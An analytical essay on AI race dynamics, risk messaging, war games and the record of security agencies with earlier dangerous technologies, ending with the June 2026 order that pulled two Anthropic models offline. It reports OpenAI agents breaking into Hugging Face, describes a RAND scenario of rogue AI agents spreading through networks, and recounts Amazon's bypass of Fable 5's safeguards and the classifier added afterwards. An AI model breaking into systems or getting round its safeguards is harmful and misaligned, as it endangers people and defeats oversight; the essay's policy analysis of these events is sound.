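Economic messages may be better at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children mobilized them most and warnings about human extinction least. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about jobs. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), an experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta with 2,142 Americans, found that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support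 for regulation and raised support for subsidies. An administration that promotes AI's benefits may therefore be reducing support for the safety tests it asks for.

Messages about loss of control became more persuasive when they described a real incident. In July 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the change had a sizable effect, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

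Engagious also changed other parts of the script and used small groups, so nobody can say how much of the change came from Hugging Face. The groups are more useful for showing how people reason. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so their concern about China was a reason to negotiate as well as to race.

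### A race for participants

People's position in a race also affects how they behave. In a July 2026 experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development without knowing when the game would end. They chose Unsafe more often when they had fallen behind or their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). Their general attitude to risk mattered less than these circumstances.

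This fits the formal race models, in which a comfortable lead allows more caution. But a policy that makes the United States more careful by extending its lead could make China less careful by putting it further behind. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, so a new experiment still needs to confirm them. Another limitation is that participants' unsafe choices could not hurt anyone outside the laboratory.

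### Intelligence Rising

Longer games let players negotiate, lie and attack one another. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Every team decides how to use its AI researchers and takes up to two other actions, such as signing a treaty or launching a cyberattack. Teams can keep their plans secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice, and a final roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

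*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The paper doesn't give counts for every outcome, but racing was common and agreements to slow down were rare. When companies' research was public, a race between them almost always followed. In the few games with an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research resources cheated. In almost every game, facilitators explicitly offered the team about to deploy its most advanced AI the choice of waiting because of safety concerns. No team ever waited, although many players knew the risks well and had spent much of the game lecturing governments about them.

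If that choice came up in about 40 games and no team waited, the true rate of waiting could still be up to 7 percent. The game's design is a bigger problem, because teams often reached transformative AI on the final turn, when it was too late to benefit from waiting, and because they had formal conditions for winning. Real companies have been a little more patient. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026, but neither had to give up a decisive victory to do so.

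In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leading side from finishing. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of such sabotage will deter countries, but it evidently didn't deter the leading sides in these games. Military conflict never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centers, and researchers lost their lives or their work. It also gave everyone a reason to rush.

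The games also support the case for guarding models. Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events, and it could erase a lead in the last turn. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that building up cyber power, the means to steal and sabotage, could be more destabilizing than building up conventional forces, possibly because teams could hide it. The NSA works on both attack and defense, so it could make the race safer by guarding models and more dangerous by building up offensive cyber power.

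The best endings followed early recognition of the problem, years of building trust and a treaty with strict verification. Even then, the facilitator usually rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe. Players representing China tended to put more effort into alignment than the companies did, and kept a steadier policy than the American government, which elections often disrupted. This is weak evidence about the real Chinese government. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, so the players were mostly acting out a Western idea of how Beijing behaves.

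These observations come from three facilitators who had helped design the game and who decided what happened in it. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common, and most of the others involved students, trainees, researchers or AI companies. Serving officials might have played quite differently.

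### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, has included people from government in its "Day After AGI" exercises. In each exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at every intellectual task.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario most relevant to loss of control, which RAND ran four times in 2025. The scenario begins with a cyberattack by an unknown attacker that kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts infrastructure around the world. A week later in the story, players learn that autonomous AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's computers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of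 those 17 were in the same session.

While the attacker was unknown, players found that their best response to one suspect would ruin their response to another.

| Suspect | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
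| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly around the world | Essential partner |

A president can't prepare to confront China's navy while asking Beijing to help shut down data centers. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attacks, such as hardening military communications and power systems and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also said uncertainty about further attacks would make them respond more aggressively. An AI system that kept attacking could therefore push two governments into war even though neither had attacked the other.

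Once they knew that AI was to blame, participants in all four sessions called cooperation with China vital and wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis. But they also wanted ways to deter China and others from exploiting the chaos, and they discussed attacking the AI, even with electromagnetic pulses. Smith and colleagues didn't count how many players chose to cooperate, retaliate or wait.

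The scenario also made cooperation easier than it would be in reality, because RAND told players what was behind the attack. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own agents. If people had died and relations with China had been tense, officials might have acted on the wrong suspicion in that time. The players' request for a faster way to trace AI attacks is therefore one of the more convincing results. A security agency is well placed to provide one, and doing so would reduce the danger from both misuse and loss of control.

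Players disagreed more when China was racing openly. In six runs of another scenario, they learned that the Chinese Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then said it had already reached AGI and asked for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold China back, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act faster, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

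Players who saw the same intelligence reports reached opposite conclusions, depending on which danger they thought was greater. This is consistent with the claim that framing shapes policy but doesn't prove it, because the players already held those views before the game. To test the claim, RAND would have to assign the framing randomly, for example by stressing China's progress in the simulated intelligence briefing in some sessions and the risk of losing control in others.

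Smith and colleagues may let future players trace the cyberattack quickly. If RAND gave that ability to randomly chosen groups, it could test whether better intelligence makes people more willing to work with China. The test would need many sessions because each has only 10 to 16 people, and the members of a group influence one another. RAND may have the capacity. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a scenario about an AI-designed virus ten times with 119 participants, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations. But RAND researcher Rich Girven says their purpose is preparedness rather than prediction.

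## The record of security agencies with earlier dangerous technologies

Governments have often made military and intelligence bodies responsible for the safety of their own dangerous technologies. The history of these cases can show what war games can't, which is how an agency behaves over decades, when it has budgets to defend and mistakes to hide. The table compares two successes and four failures using the same questions.

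| Case | Hazard | Who could overrule the operators | Who could see the accident record | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US submarines after 1963 | Flooding at depth | Navy engineering and safety offices | The Navy and Congress; the public from 2020 | One loss in 40 years |
| Locks on US nuclear weapons | Unauthorized use | The president | Officials with clearances | No known unauthorized explosion |
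| US nuclear forces in the Cold War | Accidental explosion or launch | Senior Pentagon officials | Mostly the units involved | Repeated near-accidents |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Reactor accidents and radiation | Congress | Mainly the commission | Congress abolished it |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Airborne anthrax | Nobody outside the military | The KGB | At least 66 deaths and years of false explanations |
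| The NSA's EternalBlue tool | Theft of a hacking tool | Possibly a White House-led review | Officials with clearances | More than 300,000 infected computers |

### Submarines after the Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), delivered to a congressional committee, gives the Navy's account of the accident and its response. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests not delay the ship, and found that 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints would have been substandard, but the Thresher went to sea with most of its joints untested.

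The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and that spray shorted out electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Ice then probably blocked the compressed air that should have emptied the ballast tanks. Some acoustic experts doubt that a joint failed, because recordings of the sinking lack the loud noise that a leak at that depth should have made (Cox, 2018, *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*).

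The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, and within two months created a safety program called SUBSAFE. The program is deliberately limited to keeping water out and making sure a flooded submarine can resurface. Officials certify each submarine's design, materials, construction and tests before it can operate without restrictions. They require records such as weld forms and pressure tests, and won't certify undocumented work, however good it is. Anyone who later works on a critical system has to document the job and restore the system to its certified condition.

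In the Navy's SUBSAFE program, program managers are responsible for cost and schedule, a technical office sets the standards, and a safety office audits the work. Each can block certification until a problem is resolved. In a Navy presentation, Rear Admiral Duryea calls this a "separation of powers" and justifies the cost of so much checking partly by noting that "an honest mistake can kill you just as dead as malpractice". The people who run SUBSAFE evidently take hazards seriously even when no enemy is involved.

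The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and had no SUBSAFE certification. This comparison makes the SUBSAFE program look too good, because the earlier period includes a world war and primitive boats whose gasoline engines and batteries sometimes exploded. Cox's list shows three accidental losses of commissioned submarines in the 17 years between World War II and SUBSAFE. Even if the yearly risk had never changed, there would be about an 8 percent chance that at least three of the four losses since the war fell in those 17 years.

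The engineering evidence is more convincing than the count, since SUBSAFE addresses the kind of fault that the shipyard found in the Thresher and let pass. It is harder to say which part of the program matters most. The safety office became independent only in 1985, so its independence can't explain why the Navy had lost no certified submarine in the previous 22 years. Its audits did help the Navy discover that past success had made people complacent and that they had started to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. Rear Admiral Sullivan said that the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency to the review.

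The Navy learned from the loss of the Thresher despite secrecy. Its court of inquiry heard 120 witnesses, mostly behind closed doors, but Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also investigated, issuing a report of nearly 200 pages, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* The Navy began releasing the court's records to the public only in September 2020, after volunteer researchers sued, the U.S. Naval Institute reported, but engineers who could fix the problem and a committee that could embarrass the Navy had seen the evidence decades earlier.

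### Locks and near-accidents in the same arsenal

By the early 1960s, the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with the forces of its NATO allies. President Kennedy stopped sending more after a congressional committee reported that some were poorly guarded, and engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, rushed to develop coded locks. Kennedy committed to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

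The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. They had a point, since soldiers who can't get the code can't fire the weapon in a war. Kennedy accepted that risk because he wanted control. Bellovin (2004) writes that the locks should stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, and that concern about allies was the original motive. A lock meant to keep an ally from starting a nuclear war also stops a deranged American officer. Security and safety coincided because the hazard was unauthorized use.

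The locks on nuclear weapons do much less to prevent accidents than to prevent unauthorized use. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) treats safety, security and use control as separate disciplines, and a weapon can be strong in one and weak in another. A bomb in a burning aircraft, for example, needs components that stay safe in a fire, regardless of who has the code to its lock.

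*The limits of safety*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan, studied how well the American military managed such accidents and compared two theories. High reliability theory holds that an organization can run a hazardous technology almost without accidents if it has backup systems, strict discipline and a habit of learning from mistakes. Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes others. Sagan found that backups, discipline and learning had not made the arsenal safe, and that political maneuvering and even cover-ups had limited what anyone learned from dangerous incidents.

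Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells one of his examples. When the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, an Atlas missile was ready for a test launch at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base and then launched the test missile on schedule, apparently without anyone asking how this might look to Soviet leaders.

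No American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, and a defender of high reliability theory can argue from this that the backups must have worked. But a few decades without a disaster would also be likely if the yearly risk were, say, 1 percent, since an arsenal would then have a 67 percent chance of getting through 40 years unharmed. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both theories, partly because people who use them confuse reliability with safety. The Vandenberg crew, for example, reliably launched the right missile on the right day, but the launch was still dangerous.

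Sagan argues that these organizations learn poorly because the people inside them have their own interests to protect. The Air Force's reaction to a 1980 accident near Damascus, Arkansas, fits this explanation. The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* describes how a Titan II missile exploded in its silo and threw its nine-megaton warhead several hundred feet into the air. Afterwards, the secretary of the Air Force called the Titan "a perfectly safe system to operate" and remarked that accidents happen. According to The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, Sandia's engineers eventually got better safety devices into the arsenal by persuading senior Pentagon officials, often over the objections of Air Force leaders who feared they would reduce readiness. The engineers had the technical knowledge to contradict the operators and a way to reach the operators' superiors.

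### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made America's nuclear weapons, and in 1954 Congress also told it to encourage commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later replaced the AEC as regulator, writes in its *History* that the AEC was supposed to protect the public without burdening the industry so heavily that it couldn't grow. During the 1960s, critics increasingly complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the location of plants were too lax.

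The commission tried to separate promotion and regulation internally. It put them under different officials in 1961 and in different locations in 1963, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both. In 1965 it decided not to publish new estimates of the damage a severe reactor accident could do, and they became public only in 1973. By then the commission itself wanted the two functions separated by law, as did both supporters and critics of nuclear power. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the new regulator opened in January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025).

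The AEC failed mainly by losing the public's trust, so its case is weaker evidence about accidents than the others. Splitting the agency didn't guarantee safety either, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979. SUBSAFE is still a useful contrast because the Navy's safety and technical offices also share superiors with the program managers they check. The difference may be that the Navy has to send its own people to sea in the submarines, and many of the designers and managers join the sea trials, while the AEC's commissioners wanted an industry to grow and other people lived next to the reactors.

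### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) recounts that workers at a military laboratory there had complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. Someone then removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours without it. Senior officers learned of the accident, but nobody told city officials or the Ministry of Defense in Moscow.

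Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Local officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints, and police shot stray dogs. Health workers gave out preventive antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but the military didn't tell them what they were dealing with. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, they might have saved more lives if they had known. When Soviet doctors presented the contaminated meat explanation in the United States in 1988, some of the American scientists who later disproved it found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

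Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reached Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they pieced the outbreak together from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead drawn up for compensation. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow zone about four kilometers long, running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, as far as 50 kilometers away.

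Five of the victims were military reservists who lived and worked outside the zone but had attended classes at a base inside it, starting on Monday, April 2. Between then and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the line of cases only on that Monday, which dated the accident to April 2. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the 1979 accident, acknowledged the military's responsibility as president in 1992.

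The Soviet military had an unusually strong reason to lie about the accident, because an honest report could have exposed a weapons program that was illegal under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Agencies are least likely to report accidents honestly when they can't admit to the work itself.

### The flaw behind WannaCry

The NSA's hacking tool EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former employees said that its users marveled at its power and worried about what would happen if it got out, and some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw. The agency instead kept using the tool for more than five years, according to Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. It warned Microsoft only after learning that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen the tool. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To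 Microsoft* adds that officials failed to convey to the outside world how serious the flaw was.

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft patched the flaw exploited by a hacking tool stolen from the National Security Agency. The thieves published the tool a month later, and in May criminals used it to spread the ransomware WannaCry, which infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to somebody stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military, Fortune (2017) reported. The comparison understates the problem, because software, unlike a missile, can be copied easily.

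The NSA's defenders said it needed the tool for foreign intelligence. A former White House cybersecurity official added, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame NSA for WannaCry*, that no amount of warning would have persuaded hospitals to replace old versions of Windows or install patches promptly. He is at least partly right, since many computers were still vulnerable two months after the patch. But earlier disclosure would have given their owners five years to act instead of two months, and some would have replaced their machines in that time anyway.

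The government had a procedure for weighing the intelligence value of a flaw against the risk of leaving it unpatched. Schneier reports in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that the NSA's director said the government disclosed 91 percent of the flaws it found. But the agency has the most reason to keep the flaws that work best against common software, so the other 9 percent could easily include most of the danger.

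### What unexplained secrecy costs

The NSA has also lost trust over something harmless. In 2000, the US government's standards institute published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now protect much of the internet's traffic. The NSA had supplied the "seeds", the numbers from which software calculates part of each curve, and never explained how it chose them. People suspected that it had tried many seeds until it found curves with a weakness only it knew about. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the agency did put a backdoor in a random number generator, so they had good reason to be suspicious.

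In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the company's model had traced the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves to an ordinary random number generator started with the time of day. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and calculated how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from. Even if it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable seeds for each, it would have had only about a billion choices. The best-known theory of how it might have rigged the curves required about a trillion times as many.

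Valsorda thinks the long speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography. The NSA could have prevented it by choosing seeds in a way anyone could check, for example from the digits of pi, as another group did in 2005. By the time people demanded an explanation, the agency apparently no longer had one. The employee said to have made the seeds remembered scrambling a joke about a pay raise, but that memory was wrong. The NSA now judges AI models by a secret benchmark, so people may similarly distrust even a fair verdict, especially if nobody keeps records that outsiders could later check.

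### Why six cases can't give a success rate

These six cases, two of them successes, can't show how often security agencies succeed. That would take a list of every hazard the agencies have managed, and nobody has one, partly because agencies keep their failures secret and because successes often go unnoticed. Researchers can calculate accident rates for airlines because airlines make millions of flights and can't hide a crash. In 1995, a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best, according to Reason (1997).

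Famous cases are also unlikely to be typical. Dhawan and colleagues counted 70 reported outbreaks from laboratory leaks and studied seven that other researchers had already examined closely. They say the warning signs they found are meant to generate hypotheses, not to establish an outbreak's origin. Popular success stories also omit inconvenient details. A witness praising SUBSAFE told the Senate Energy Committee that the United States had lost no submarine in the 48 years since the program began, omitting the loss of the Scorpion.

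With so few cases, some explanation will often fit by luck. Suppose a historian considers 20 possible causes of success, and each has a 50 percent chance of being present in any given case. Any one cause then has a 1 in 64 chance of being present in both successes and absent from all four failures, and the chance that at least one of the 20 fits this pattern is about 27 percent. The pattern would also change if a case moved from one group to the other. For example, a reasonable person could count the nuclear arsenal as a success because none of its weapons exploded by accident.

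These cases are most useful for ruling out simple claims. Military secrecy doesn't always prevent learning, since the Navy learned from the loss of the Thresher. A security mission doesn't guarantee safety either, since the officials who ran the nuclear arsenal put locks on weapons but also covered up accidents. Safety seems to depend on whether someone can stop the operators, whether honest accident reports reach people who can act on them, and whether the agency itself suffers when things go wrong. All three conditions are harder to arrange for AI.

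### Applying the conditions to AI

The Navy could stop a submarine because it owned the vessel, and it wrote SUBSAFE's requirements into its contracts with shipyards. A government can do the same with the AI systems it buys. But private companies build frontier models mainly for other customers, and the June 2026 order gives officials no power to demand a repair. The evaluators embedded at AI companies have good access but no veto like that of SUBSAFE's safety office. One advantage of private ownership is that an agency has less reason to cover up a company's accident than its own. This advantage shrinks if the agency comes to depend on the company's models.

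AI models are also harder to certify because they change quickly. SUBSAFE's rules changed 37 times in the first 11 years, so a strict program can adapt, but the submarines took years to build. The Navy also knows which parts keep the water out and can recheck only those after a repair. A developer that retrains a model can't be sure which behaviors have changed, so a certificate would be valid only until the next update unless someone repeated the tests. Requiring all companies to wait for those tests would work much like the Navy's depth limit, which applied to the whole fleet while investigators found out what had happened.

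Reports of AI accidents also have to reach more organizations. The Navy's inquiry served a single fleet, while several competing companies train AI models in similar ways and could all make the same mistake. Even within one company, leaders can miss a warning, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI published accounts of their incidents in 2026, far sooner after the events than the Soviet Union did with its own. The Thresher case suggests that some details could stay secret without much harm, as long as every developer and the people defending hospitals and utilities got the warning. Speed matters more than it did for submarines, because a report that takes two years may describe models that nobody uses anymore.

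Only some AI accidents would harm the security agencies themselves. An escaped agent that attacked military networks would hurt the NSA directly, so the agency's interest in preventing one would be close to the public's. A model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws is more like EternalBlue, because the agency would gain from using it and the victims of a leak would mostly be elsewhere. Someone who does not benefit from the model's hacking ability should therefore have a say in what happens to the model.

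The ease of copying a model weakens the comparison with nuclear locks most of all. A lock on a nuclear weapon is useful because the weapon is a physical object that is hard to steal and, supposedly, impossible to fire without the code. A model's refusals are a much weaker lock, because someone who steals the weights can remove them and make as many copies as they like. Guarding the weights protects people only until the first successful theft. After that, as with EternalBlue, they are protected mainly by whatever patches they have already installed.

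Hoarding security flaws is harder to defend than it was in 2017, because an agency can no longer assume that few others will find them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using its model had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The company told government and industry partners and HAWK's developers before publishing, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). Disclosure was easy because neither finding affected systems in use. It would be much harder if a company's model found a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited and an intelligence agency asked the company to keep it secret.

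## Case one: the June 2026 order that took two models offline

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which relies on voluntary cooperation, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models. The company then switched both models off for everyone. According to The Next Web (2026), this was the first time the US government had used such controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

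### A blacklisted supplier

Anthropic and the administration had already spent months fighting over who decides what the military may do with an AI model. The company had a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). When the two sides renegotiated terms in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", Axios reported. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons.

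Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to agree. When it didn't, he announced that nobody who did business with the US military could do business with Anthropic. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) recounts that Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts over risks such as spying or sabotage. The government normally reserves this label for foreign adversaries.

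The Pentagon had a legitimate worry that a commander might learn in the middle of an operation that a supplier had trained its software to refuse. But Anthropic's two limits were also safety measures, since governments can misuse AI and an autonomous weapon can pick the wrong target. The Pentagon could have bought its AI elsewhere. Judge Rita Lin, who temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

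In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release publicly. Anthropic gave access to about 40 organizations, which mostly used the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino argue that limited access like this gives defenders an advantage only if they share their findings quickly enough for others to patch the weaknesses.

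The NSA was also using Mythos Preview, two sources told Axios, even though it is part of the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic. The Pentagon's lawyers were arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security. Both positions are defensible, because scanning a network with a model is less risky than depending on it in combat, but Trump had told agencies to stop all use of Anthropic's technology.

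### Shut down in a day

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

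On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials after its researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Bessent (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

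Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

Lutnick required a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. He said he required it because he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, Reuters (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans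 as well.

### Whether a prompt is an export

Export law mostly covers things that leave the country, but the "deemed export" rule extends it to some domestic transfers. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California who gives controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague in the same office may therefore need a license, just as if he had mailed them to China.

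The rule applies only when a company "releases" technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who types a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Commerce said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

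Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which can transfer some of a model's technology to people who see only its answers. Anthropic itself often complains about the practice. Harvard Law Review compares it to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously work backward from object code to something like the source code, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover object code.

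The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that some individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. That argument would fit a model that can write working attack tools, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and didn't name any such item.

The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but restricted people from every country. Mayer Brown thought the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on that ground. In July, Commerce's head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could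 apparently act without first asking the NSA or the Energy Department.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore send another company the same kind of letter, and that company's rights would be as unclear as Anthropic's were.

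### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organizations as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Returning Mythos 5 first makes sense if the danger was that a model might reach the wrong people, because Commerce knew who would be using it.

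Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to its other partners, some of them abroad.

The main technical change was a new classifier for Fable 5. The classifier is a smaller AI system that detects and blocks the behavior Amazon had reported. Blocked requests go to an older model instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

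Someone who keeps trying can still get past a safeguard that blocks 99 percent of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic has two partial answers. It says the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to catch people who misuse the model.

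### Whether the danger justified the order

Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce Amazon's findings. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had only asked what normal defenders would ask.

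If this is right, the bypass added almost nothing to the risk that existing models already posed. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, and from an expert it chose. But the government has not published contrary evidence.

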